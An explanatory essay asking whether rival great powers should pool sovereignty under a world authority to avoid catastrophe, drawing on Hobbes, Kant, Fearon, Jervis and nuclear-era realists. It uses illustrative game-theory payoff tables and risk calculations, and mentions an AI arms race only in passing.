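# Hobbes, Kant and the case for a world authority: can rival great powers pool sovereignty to avoid catastrophe?

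## Why do great powers compete when all would be safer if they stopped?

World government is the idea of all humankind living under one political authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *World Government* (2006) traces the idea from Dante, who wanted a universal monarch to judge the quarrels of kings, to Albert Einstein, who in 1946 called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. Modern arguments about it draw on two philosophers. Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) held that people are safe only under a common power strong enough to compel them, and later writers have asked whether this is also true of states. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) proposed a voluntary federation of lawful states, each keeping its own government.

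The question matters most for technologies that could destroy every side in a conflict. Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that competing great powers tend to develop them carelessly. Their main example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. They expect great-power rivalry to drive an arms race in artificial intelligence as well.

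### States without a government above them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sovereignty* defines the term as "supreme authority within a territory". A sovereign state has the final say at home, and no outsider is entitled to overrule it. A world of such states is in anarchy, which in the study of international relations means that no authority above states can compel them. Anarchy in this sense is not disorder, since states still trade, form alliances and sign treaties, but they have no police to call if a neighbour attacks or a treaty partner cheats.

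A great power is, roughly, a state strong enough to hold its own in a war against any other. Scholars have no agreed definition, and Lindberg notes in a review that the historian Brendan Simms lists typical characteristics instead. Realists explain what states do mainly by power and the wish to survive. One of them, the political scientist Mearsheimer (2025), counts three great powers today: the United States, China and Russia. He says China and Russia regained that status around 2017.

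In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer gives the realist account of why great powers compete. Any of them might one day attack another, and because the victim might not survive, leaders worry constantly even if the chance of attack is small. They cannot rely on judging each other's intentions, because intentions change. In 1945 the United States was allied with China against Japan, but within five years it had sided with Japan against China. So each state arms in peacetime, and its rivals arm in response.

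John Herz named this pattern the security dilemma in 1950. The standard treatment, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), defines it as a situation in which many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. In private life, people can usually protect themselves without threatening their neighbours, for example by putting bars on their windows. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. German leaders thought it left their overseas trade vulnerable. When Germany built a fleet of its own before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Each government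 had reason to feel threatened by the other's navy, whether or not the other wanted war.

Scholars disagree about how strongly the security dilemma pushes states to compete. Jervis thinks its strength varies, and that it eases when states are hard to conquer or when defence is easier than attack. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait to see what an ambitious neighbour intended. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait, and claimed a right to interfere in the affairs of smaller states. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. The historical record partly supports both views. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, calls great-power competition endemic to the modern system, but wars have been unevenly spread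 over time. According to a summary in the magazine India's World, he counts nine wars between great powers from 1800 to 1945, followed by a Cold War in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely without fighting each other directly.

### Why a promise to stop may not be enough

If competition harms both sides and war harms them more, governments ought to be able to strike a deal. The central puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is why they sometimes fail to. Both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting, so some settlement always exists that would leave both better off than war. Fearon argues that an explanation of war must therefore show what stops states from reaching that settlement, not only that nothing under anarchy stops them from using force.

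Part of Fearon's answer is that states bluff, since they have private knowledge of their own strength and reasons to misstate it. The other part is the commitment problem, in which two states can't reach a deal they would both prefer to war because at least one of them would later have reason to break it. He gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to keep the peace.

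A large enough first-strike advantage can defeat any treaty. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, whichever strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning it, and a war costs each of them 15. A surprise attack is then worth 55 to either state (70 minus 15), so each will hold off only if peace gives it at least 55. Together they would need 110, and there is only 100 to share. An even split would therefore fail, even though it would leave both better off than a war in which they attacked simultaneously. Fearon himself doubts that first-strike advantages have often been so large, and notes that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in the offensive did not reason this way.

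Fearon thinks a slower version is more common, in which one state is rising and another declining. The rising state would gladly offer concessions to avoid being attacked while it is weak, but it cannot bind itself not to demand more once it is strong. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war of this kind. A state close to a decisive new weapon is in the position of the rising power, whatever it promises about how it will use the weapon.

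### An arms race in numbers

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what an authority above states would change. Suppose two powers, A and B, must each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology or hold back. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and higher is better. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
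|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust does not help, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back.

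If an authority detects racing with probability *d* and fines the racer an amount *F*, the expected fine for racing is *dF*. When B holds back, A gets 4 − *dF* from racing and 3 from holding back. When B races, A gets 1 − *dF* from racing and 0 from holding back. Holding back is therefore better for A whatever B does, as long as *dF* is greater than 1. An authority that catches half of all violations needs a fine above 2, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine above 10. If the fine is too small, it reduces the racers' payoffs without changing their behaviour. The calculation also assumes that somebody can collect from a great power that refuses to pay, which is the main difficulty. Situations like this, in which each side gains by cheating even if the other complies, pose an enforcement problem.

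Suppose that winning the race is itself dangerous, because the technology may escape the winner's control or cause an accident that harms everyone. Racing alone is then worth 2 instead of 4, while the other payoffs stay the same.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now wants to hold back too. A's only reason to race is the fear that B will. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B holds back. Holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A does better by holding back when *p* is above one half. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the two powers reach depends on their beliefs about each other. Game theorists call this the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each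 run off after a rabbit. It is an assurance problem, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but doubts that the other will.

How much trust a state needs before it holds back depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. Jervis thought the fear of being left behind drove the security dilemma more than anything else. In the second game, if a state left behind ends up with −2 instead of 0, A must be more than three-quarters sure that B will hold back before it does the same. If a state left behind still gets 0.5, A only needs to be more than one-third sure. A state that can survive being cheated is therefore more able to hold back while it waits to see what its rival does.

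Penalties also work differently in the second game. With an expected fine of *dF*, A holds back when *p* exceeds (1 − *dF*)/2. An expected fine of 0.5, which would achieve nothing in the first game, lowers the trust A needs from one half to one quarter. A weak authority with a few inspectors may therefore help a good deal when powers are merely nervous of each other, though it may help very little if each would like to win.

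Hobbes's remedy, a power that can punish, fits the first game. Kant's fits the second, because constitutional government and a league of states give each side reason to believe the other will hold back. Much of the dispute between their followers is about which game states are playing.

That is hard to find out. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 that sets out something close to a payoff table. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would have spent a good deal of money without changing their relative positions. The staff officers favoured building but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. They therefore did not consider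 whether Britain would have preferred that outcome to having the only railway, which is what distinguishes the two games.

Fearon doubts that the second game explains much, because he thinks two states whose only problem was coordination could surely solve it by talking. If he is right, a race that continues through years of diplomacy is some evidence that one side does want to win, or at least that the other side cannot rule this out. Jervis argues that talking might still fail because leaders cannot bind their successors, and a state that is content today may not be tomorrow. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) explains why motive matters in practice. The usual prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, but an insecure state needs more careful handling because measures meant to deter it may make it more insecure.

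Repetition can also turn the enforcement problem into one of assurance, without any authority. Suppose A and B play the first game every year, and any cheating ends restraint for good. A cheat gains 1 once and then loses 2 every year, so cheating brings no net gain as long as each year matters at least a third as much as the year before. This stops working in cases like that of Fearon's gunslingers, where losing a single round means elimination and there are no later rounds in which to punish the cheat. The technologies that make a world authority seem most necessary are also the most likely to let one side eliminate the other in a single round.

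### Leagues, federations and a world state

"Common authority" can mean several different things. A league is a voluntary association of states that keep their own force and may leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Federalism* (2003) calls this a confederation and says that members can typically veto many decisions, which bind governments but do not apply directly to citizens. The thirteen American states formed a league before 1787. A federation is a union whose central government makes and enforces law in some matters while the members keep control of the rest, under a constitution that neither level of government can change alone. Madison and Hamilton argued for replacing the American league with a federation. They wanted central enforcement and laws that applied directly to individuals because they thought members of a league would comply only in part. Kant's "federation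 of free states" is, on the usual reading, a league.

A world state would be an authority with a legitimate monopoly on major force worldwide. None exists, and most proposals call for much less. A six-level scale helps to place them.

| Level of authority | What the body can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consultation | Bring governments together to talk | G20 summits |
| 2. Common rules | Hold members to shared rules, with no inspectors of its own | The United Nations Charter's ban on attacking another state's independence or territory |
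| 3. Outside inspection | Send its own staff to check | The International Atomic Energy Agency's visits to civilian nuclear plants |
| 4. Binding majority decisions | Bind a member that voted against | European Union votes on most trade policy |
| 5. Control of dangerous assets | Own or run whatever could do the harm | The American plan of 1946 for an international atomic authority, which never came into force |
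| 6. Monopoly of force | Overpower any member | None worldwide; Einstein's world government would have been one |

The levels run from less to more intrusive, but a body need not move through them in order. In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish delegation from pooling, which the scale combines. Delegation means handing tasks such as inspection to international officials. Pooling means giving up the national veto in a collective decision. A body can have a large and expert staff and still be unable to overrule a single government. States pool sovereignty only where a common body can bind a member state that disagrees, which begins at the fourth level.

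Supporters of world government tend to cite many past unions, alliances and agencies as precedents. An example has to pass three tests to count as a case of states pooling sovereignty under technological pressure.

1. The parties were independent beforehand. This rules out federations such as Belgium and Spain, where a single state handed powers down to its regions.

2. The body can bind a dissenting member. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) observe that some international organisations decide by binding majority while others require unanimity or let members opt out, and only the first kind passes. The United Nations Security Council passes for most countries and fails for the five that hold a veto, which include all three of Mearsheimer's great powers.

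3. A technology's danger or demands was a documented reason for the change. The evidence has to come from treaties, debates or the papers of the people involved. It is not enough that a union and an invention arrived in the same decade, since states also unite to trade, or against a common enemy whose weapons are no newer than their own.

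## Why did Hobbes think people need a sovereign but states do not?

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, just after the English civil wars, and he worried far more about civil war than about war between kingdoms. The book's central argument, in chapters 13 to 17, begins with the state of nature, the condition of people who have no government over them. It ends with a sovereign, a person or assembly whose decisions everyone has agreed to treat as their own. Hobbes thought kings lived in a state of nature too, yet he never proposed a sovereign over them.

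### From equality to war

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that nobody is strong enough to be safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. This rough equality of ability makes people equally hopeful of getting what they want, so two people who want something they cannot share become enemies. A farmer who plants and builds on good land can expect others to band together to take his crop, and perhaps his life or liberty. Whoever drives him out then faces the same danger from the next group.

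Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (by which he means distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them fight for reputation, even over a word or a smile they take as a slight.

Distrust does the most damage, because it makes even peaceable people attack. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable way for anyone to protect himself is "anticipation", which means overpowering others by force or trickery until nobody left is strong enough to threaten him. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, so even those who would gladly live within modest bounds cannot survive by defence alone.

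The worse it is to be caught off guard, the fewer aggressors it takes to make peaceable people strike first. In the Stag Hunt from the previous section, suppose that a person who holds back while the other strikes will die, an outcome worth −18 instead of 0. Holding back then makes sense only for someone more than 95 per cent sure that the other will too. If more than one stranger in twenty is an aggressor, and aggressors look like everybody else, peaceable people should also strike first.

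Hobbes calls the result war, meaning the whole period in which people know that others are ready to fight, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Nobody farms, builds or trades by sea if someone else is likely to take the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He asks readers who doubt this to consider why they carry weapons on journeys and lock their chests at home, even though laws and armed officers protect them.

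### Why promises fail without force

Hobbes argues that fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline people towards peace, and that anyone can work out the terms by reasoning. He calls these terms laws of nature, meaning general rules that forbid people to do what would destroy their own lives. His argument for a sovereign depends on three of them.

1. Seek peace wherever there is hope of it, and otherwise use every advantage of war.

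2. Give up the right to all things if others will do the same, and keep only as much liberty against them as you would allow them against you.

3. Keep your covenants. A covenant is an agreement in which at least one side has to perform later, and the other has to trust it in the meantime.

Hobbes's laws of nature always oblige people to want peace, but to act peaceably only when others will too. Someone who kept every promise among people who kept none would "make himself a prey to others". Reasonable people in the state of nature therefore have an assurance problem, and any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant of mutual trust.

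Hobbes thinks some agreements bind even in the state of nature. A prisoner who promises a ransom in return for his life owes the money. A weak prince who accepts a bad peace from a strong one out of fear must keep it, unless some new cause for fear arises. Hobbes also answers a character he calls the fool, who holds that breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it is to one's advantage. He replies that nobody survives alone in the state of nature, and that a known cheat can find allies only through their mistake, which no sensible person would count on. But this reply covers only cases where the other side has already performed or where some power can compel performance, so it does not reassure someone who must perform first without such a power.

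Hobbes's solution is a power that can threaten "some punishment greater than the benefit they expect by the breach". This is the condition for deterrence from the first game in the previous section, except that Hobbes leaves out the chance that the cheat escapes detection. Penalties also ease the assurance problem, so he can recommend a sovereign without deciding which of the two problems people face.

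In chapter 17 of Leviathan, Hobbes argues that nothing weaker than a sovereign can keep people safe. A small group is not safe, because a few extra men on the other side would decide the battle. In a large group, members who all follow their own judgement hinder one another. Allies who unite for a single war fall out once they have no common enemy. Bees and ants live together without a government, but unlike people, they do not compete for honour or think themselves wiser than whoever is in charge.

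The only remedy, according to Hobbes, is for people to confer "all their power and strength" on one person or one assembly. Each person in effect agrees with every other to give up his right to govern himself, on condition that they do the same. The ruler makes no promise in return, so Hobbes concludes in chapter 18 that a sovereign cannot break the covenant and no subject can claim to be free of it on that ground. Subjects keep only the rights that nobody could sensibly mean to give away, such as the right to resist someone trying to kill them.

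### Agreement and conquest

Hobbes thinks a commonwealth, his word for a state, can begin in two ways. In a commonwealth by institution, people agree among themselves to submit to a ruler. In a commonwealth by acquisition, they submit to someone who already has the power to kill them, such as a conqueror who spares their lives on that condition. According to Chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, the only difference is that people who institute a sovereign fear one another, while those who submit to a conqueror fear him. Since fear is the motive in both cases, Hobbes sees no reason to treat a promise to a conqueror as less binding.

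A conqueror becomes sovereign only when the defeated accept his authority. In *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, Jaede (2015) explains that after an invasion the old state dissolves, and its subjects are free to submit to the victor to keep their lives and liberty. The victor then takes in those he thinks he can trust. Hobbes praised the Romans for giving conquered nations the privileges and even the name of Romans. On this view, conquest can end hostility that a peace treaty would only interrupt.

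Forsyth (1979), in *Thomas Hobbes and the external relations of states*, asks whether a commonwealth by acquisition, formed when people submit to a conqueror, is a real step out of the state of nature or just "the state of nature congealed". Forsyth notes that Locke and Rousseau firmly took the second view.

Hobbes's two origins of sovereignty, agreement and conquest, both have counterparts among states. States could jointly set up a power able to coerce them all (the Hobbesian route by agreement), or one state or coalition could become so strong that the rest had to submit (the Hobbesian route by conquest). Hobbes recommended neither as a way to govern the world.

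### Kings as gladiators

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes uses kings to answer the objection that the state of nature never existed. He concedes that it was never general over the whole world, but claims that people in parts of America lived in it and that civil war shows what it would be like. He adds that kings in every age have faced one another "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring countries. He calls this a posture of war, but says it does not lead to the misery of ungoverned individuals, because kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects".

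A fort that threatens a neighbouring state also protects the farms and workshops behind it. A person alone in the state of nature has to stop ploughing to stand guard, but a kingdom can post soldiers on the frontier while everyone else keeps working.

Hobbes assumed that kings distrusted one another. In his earlier book *De Cive*, he calls peace between commonwealths "a breathing time" in which each watches the other and relies on its rival's weakness more than on treaties. He says rulers have a duty to keep spies, soldiers, forts and money ready before danger comes, and to weaken foreigners they suspect, by trickery or by force. But he advises against war for profit, which he compares to playing dice, because many lose their estates by it and few improve them.

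Hobbes saw a limited use for treaties. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, he says that if nobody can compel the members of a league to keep their covenants, the league is valid only until one of them has just cause to distrust another. He still calls leagues between commonwealths lawful and "profitable for the time they last". He is much more suspicious of leagues among the subjects of a single state. Their sovereign protects them, so he thinks they seldom need a league and are probably plotting something if they form one.

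In chapter 13, Hobbes gives only one reason for treating kings differently from other people, which is the industry of their subjects. Commentators have added others. Grewal (2016), in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, reports that Charles Beitz and Glen Newey both point to the unequal strength of states. Spinoza, in his *Political Treatise* (1677), observed that a person has to sleep every day and may fall ill, while a state can always keep watch. Other differences come from combining things Hobbes says in different places.

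| Difference | Who makes the point | Why anarchy would be safer for states |
|---|---|---|
| Internal order | Hobbes | Subjects can work while the army stands guard |
| Warning and preparation | Hobbes describes the spies and forts; Grewal draws the conclusion | A state that can see an attack coming has less need to strike first |
| Unequal strength | Beitz and Newey | A strong state has little to fear from a weak one |
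| No need to sleep | Spinoza | A state can guard itself at all hours |
| Slower death | Hobbes says when a state dissolves; Jaede draws the conclusion | An army has to lose in the field first, and most subjects usually survive |

Unequal strength is the most doubtful of these. Jaede argues almost the opposite, that states of roughly equal strength deter one another. Hobbes says in chapter 17 that a group is large enough to be safe when its enemy has no advantage obvious enough to tempt him to attack, which supports Jaede. Equality gives people reason to fear each other because a weak man can stab a strong one in his sleep. It makes states safer because an invader has to defeat an army, and he will probably fail against one as large as his own.

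If that is right, states are safer than people mainly because they can survive a surprise attack, so they need much less trust in a rival to refrain from attacking first.

Slower death also has exceptions. Hobbes himself recorded that Cromwell's forces killed or drove out a great part of the population of Ireland.

### Do Hobbes's premises lead to a world government?

Hedley Bull, a leading theorist of international relations, popularised the term "domestic analogy" for the argument that states, like individuals, can live in order only under a common power. According to Grewal, Bull found just half of this argument in Hobbes. Hobbes says that states are in a state of nature, but he never says that they should contract their way out of it, or that they could. Bull's explanation was that states are less vulnerable than people. Jaede's reading is similar. (Kant later rejected the analogy for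 a different reason, which was that states already have a lawful constitution at home.)

Grewal thinks Hobbes had a more hopeful reason for not proposing a world state, which is that he expected well-ordered commonwealths to bring peace abroad as well as at home. Under a secure sovereign, citizens would lose much of their fear and their appetite for glory, and a world of such states would have little to fight about. A world state was easy enough to imagine in the seventeenth century, since Roman emperors and medieval popes had claimed authority over the whole earth. The best evidence for Grewal's reading is the dedication of *De Cive*, where Hobbes writes that if people understood human conduct as exactly as they understand geometry, they might never have to fight again, except over living space as the population grew.

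Grewal admits that his reconstruction is speculative, and some of Hobbes's other remarks count against it. In a late dialogue on English law, a lawyer says that nations cannot expect lasting peace because no common power exists to punish them. Jaede takes this as Hobbes's own opinion, but Grewal does not, because Hobbes disliked lawyers and apparently left the dialogue unfinished. However, Hobbes makes much the same point in his own voice in the "breathing time" passage of *De Cive*. He clearly thought that hostility between states was bearable, but there is much less evidence that he thought it could be ended.

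Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, starts from Hobbes's premises but reaches the opposite conclusion. He accepts that Hobbes never made this argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Only the safety and interests of individuals matter in themselves. States matter as far as they serve them.

2. Hobbes's state of nature already contained families, alliances and some working agreements, so a world of organised states may still be a state of nature.

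3. That world exposes individuals to serious and lasting dangers. Sætra's examples are Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the environmental crisis.

4. Reason tells people in a state of nature to leave it by setting up a sovereign.

5. People should therefore look for a workable route to a world government, and take it if one appears.

This argument is better than one that treats states as people, because it concerns the people inside states and so does not depend on whether states sleep or how quickly they die. Sætra also answers Beitz directly, arguing that nuclear weapons have made whole states vulnerable to sudden destruction and that their leaders were always as mortal as anyone else.

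The first step is faithful to Hobbes. *De Cive* says that a state exists for the sake of its subjects, and that their safety includes living well as well as staying alive. The problem is the move from the third step to the fourth. Hobbes told people to accept an absolute ruler because life without one was miserable, not simply because they faced serious danger, and he denied that anarchy among kings leads to the same misery. Sætra's argument works only if it does lead to that misery, or something close to it.

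Sætra discusses the sentence in which Hobbes denies this. Sætra argues that the state of nature was never as bad as its famous description, which he thinks Hobbes exaggerated for effect. A milder state of nature looks more like the modern world, but it also gives people less reason to submit to an all-powerful ruler. For the argument to work, the state of nature has to be mild enough to include present-day states and still bad enough to justify a world sovereign.

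Sætra's two examples, Ukraine and environmental damage, do not settle this. Ukraine is the stronger one, because a government whose towns are being bombarded is failing to uphold the industry of its subjects. But Hobbes's answer for a defeated people is to submit to the victor, which is bleak and does not require a world government. Hobbes did not discuss environmental damage, and much of it comes from the industry that the forts were there to protect, so Sætra has to supply most of that argument himself.

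Another problem is who could sign the contract. Sætra wants individuals to sign it, but nearly all of them already have a sovereign, and in chapter 18 Hobbes says that subjects may not covenant to obey anyone else without their sovereign's permission. Sætra points out that this duty ends when a sovereign can no longer protect them. But for Hobbes that happens only at final defeat, when the state's army can no longer keep the field, so citizens still owe obedience to a working state that might one day be attacked. A world government by agreement would therefore need the consent of sovereigns, and whether they have reason to give it depends on the comparison between states and persons that Sætra hoped to avoid.

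Conquest could create a world government without states' consent. Sætra quotes Bull's remark that Hobbes seems to leave us "without any good reason to resist" a world government formed this way. Sætra thinks modern weapons could make the attempt too dangerous. He considers a gradual transfer of authority to a body like the United Nations more likely, though he agrees with realists that even this is improbable.

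Hobbes accepted that kings had no sovereign above them because he thought their armed posture protected their subjects' industry. That was a factual claim, and it could stop being true. In his day, an invader usually had to get past forts and garrisons to reach the farms and workshops behind them. During the Cold War, David Gauthier and others considered the possibility of a weapon that could destroy the farms and workshops while the garrisons were still standing. If such a weapon existed, the kings' armed posture would no longer protect their subjects' industry, and Hobbes would have lost his reason for tolerating it.

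## Do weapons that can destroy any state extend Hobbes's argument to states?

A nuclear missile can destroy a city without getting past the army that defends it. Many writers since 1945 have concluded that Hobbes's reason for leaving kings without a ruler no longer holds, and that states now need a common power just as people do. The philosopher Gregory Kavka named this the Nuclear World Government Argument in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). Versions differ, but the argument depends on something like these six premises.

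1. People without a common power should set one up if their lives are in serious danger without it and nothing weaker would protect them.

2. Hobbes could tolerate anarchy among states because each state was able to shield its subjects from the others.

3. No state can shield its subjects from a nuclear attack.

4. As long as separate states hold nuclear weapons, there is some chance every year of a war that would destroy them, and over time this adds up to a large chance.

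5. Nothing weaker than a common power in control of the weapons would reduce the danger enough.

6. States could set up such a power without starting the war they hoped to avoid, and people would be safer under it than without it.

It follows that states, for the sake of the people in them, should put their nuclear weapons under a common power.

### The end of the hard shell

David Gauthier, whose work on Hobbes appeared during the Cold War, wrote that anarchy among states "proves tolerable because it lacks the fundamental equality" Hobbes saw among individuals (quoted in Naishtat, *Continuity of Political Philosophy*). A strong kingdom could destroy a weak one, but the weak one could not do the same in return. Naishtat points out that this was true of the international relations Hobbes knew, before nuclear deterrence. Today a country as poor as North Korea can threaten American cities, much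 as Hobbes's weakest man could kill the strongest.

However, nuclear weapons have created this equality for only a few states. Nye's *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* counts nine that have them. The rest cannot destroy the United States, just as Genoa could not have destroyed France in Hobbes's day. Equality was a doubtful explanation in any case, since two armies of the same size may deter each other. The argument is stronger if it starts from vulnerability, which all states share whether or not they have nuclear weapons.

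John Herz, who named the security dilemma, took this approach in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) and in a book two years later. He thought the modern state depended on a "hard shell" of defences around its territory. According to Stirk's *John H. Herz* (2005), Herz took the idea from Leibniz, who held that a sovereign can force his subjects to obey while no superior can force him. A state therefore had to be large enough to defend itself. Herz noted that the League of Nations turned down Liechtenstein because it was too small to do so.

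Herz thought that economic blockade, propaganda and bombers had begun to crack the state's shell before anyone had built an atomic bomb. He quotes Benjamin Franklin, who watched a balloon rise over Paris in 1783 and wondered what prince could afford enough troops to guard his whole country against ten thousand men descending from the clouds. Nuclear weapons completed the process by bypassing the shell, and Herz concluded that "insecurity is all pervading".

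In Herz's history, gunpowder made castles useless, and larger territorial states took over protecting people. If no state can now keep out a nuclear attack, that role might pass to something larger still, and only a world authority would have no neighbours to fear. But Herz did not ultimately draw this conclusion. In 1968 he called his earlier essay somewhat rash and described a "new territoriality", in which states might recover some of their old role. He was not confident that they would, but he thought the alternative was "genuine, raw chaos", not supranational government.

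Hobbes's own test was whether subjects could carry on their industry, and it also gives a less alarming result than Herz's. People living under the threat of nuclear war have farmed, built and traded more than any earlier generation. The threat has not made daily life miserable, so the argument has to rest on the chance of a future nuclear war.

### Morgenthau's change of mind

Hans Morgenthau was the leading American realist of the mid-twentieth century and an unlikely supporter of world government. But in his textbook *Politics Among Nations* (1948), he wrote that a world state "cannot be established under present moral, social, and political conditions". Nøhr (2012) explains in *The Existentialistic Premise of the Thermonuclear Dilemma* that Morgenthau thought states grew out of communities and saw no world community that could produce a world state.

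By 1960 Morgenthau was arguing that no state could protect its citizens against an all-out atomic attack. He wrote that governments should "make themselves superfluous" as guardians of their frontiers by handing their nuclear weapons to an agency with worldwide powers. Rolf (2013), in *Order and Justice on an International Scale*, quotes this passage and a 1961 address in which Morgenthau spoke of merging all national sovereignties into one world state. Einstein and Morgenthau had both fled Nazi Germany, and Rolf thinks such writers feared a future aggressor like Hitler who had nuclear weapons.

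Morgenthau changed his mind less than these quotations suggest. In 1954 he already wrote that peace between nations could be as secure as peace within them only once they had surrendered their most destructive weapons to a higher authority. He thought all along that permanent peace required a world state, but he changed his mind about how long humanity could wait for one. In the 1950s both superpowers built thermonuclear bombs, far more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and Morgenthau came to think it absurd to keep treating war as a last resort of policy.

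Morgenthau still could not say how a world state would come about. As *Hans Morgenthau and the World State* (Speer, 1968) explains, he held that world government required a world community, and that no sense of community could form until national leaders had eased their quarrels through wise diplomacy. His practical advice to governments in 1960 was therefore much the same as it had been in 1948.

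### How a small yearly risk adds up

Morgenthau's urgency makes sense if the risk of nuclear war accumulates. If the chance of a nuclear war is *p* in any given year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one war in that period is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of at least one in a century | Chance of none from 1949 to 2026 |
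|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 93% |

With a 1 per cent risk of war each year, war is more likely than not within 70 years. At 0.1 per cent, the chance of war in the next hundred years is only about 10 per cent. The case for a world authority is far stronger at the higher figure.

We cannot tell from history which figure is closer to the truth. The last column of the table begins in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and two rivals had nuclear weapons for the first time. Going 77 years without a nuclear war would have been lucky if the yearly risk had been 3 per cent, but unsurprising at either of the lower figures. Someone who began by thinking 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should now favour 0.1 per cent by only about two to one.

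The calculation makes two assumptions, and neither is quite true. One is that the risk stays constant, but it was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in a quiet year. These ups and downs matter less than the trend, however. If a yearly risk of 1 per cent halved every twenty years, the total risk over the first century would be about 25 per cent, and it would hardly rise after that. Nøhr quotes the historian Campbell Craig's claim that deterrence is "bound to fail" in the long term. This is true if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, but not necessarily if it keeps shrinking.

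The other assumption is that each year is independent of the last. A bad crisis may soon lead to another, or it may frighten governments into being more careful. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate quickly.

Estimating the yearly risk by looking at its causes is no easier. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, cites a war game about a Chinese-American conflict over Taiwan, run by teams from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Washington think tank. Three of its fifteen runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties. If one in five such wars would end that way, a 1 per cent yearly chance of war over Taiwan would add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, and a 5 per cent chance would add 1 percentage point. But fifteen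 runs are too few to establish the one-in-five figure, and nobody knows how likely the war is.

Estimates also depend on what counts as a nuclear war. Deudney (2024) writes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that a large one might make humanity extinct. A war in which each side used one or two bombs would be horrifying, but most states would survive. The argument for a world authority depends mainly on the risk of the larger war, which is presumably less likely.

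### Deterrence as a substitute for a sovereign

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist and influential realist, thought that nuclear weapons already supplied the fear of punishment that Hobbes wanted from a sovereign. If he was right, states do not need a common power to keep the peace, so Hobbes's argument does not extend to them.

Waltz's reply depends on a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after suffering a full nuclear attack. States usually secure it by hiding missiles in submarines, where an attacker cannot find them all. Rolf quotes the philosopher Marshall Cohen, who observed that nuclear states, unlike Hobbes's individuals or people fighting a duel with guns, "can respond in kind after they have been hit". The submarines do not protect the people at home, but they remove the main reason for striking first. A government that knows it can always hit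 back can wait, even when it distrusts its rival.

The threat also does not have to be very believable. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from winning a war and lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation. It does better to keep the peace as long as it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 1 per cent, whereas few police forces could deter a burglar with so small a chance of punishment.

Craig writes in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that Waltz regarded deterrence as essentially a perfect defence and held that a world full of nuclear-armed states would never see war, so he criticised efforts to stop the weapons from spreading. Hedley Bull did not go so far, but he thought nuclear weapons had made international anarchy "not less but more tolerable". Rolf thinks this kind of reasoning is why the case for a nuclear world authority went out of fashion. By that reasoning, the nuclear powers would have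 gained little safety from one and given up a great deal of sovereignty.

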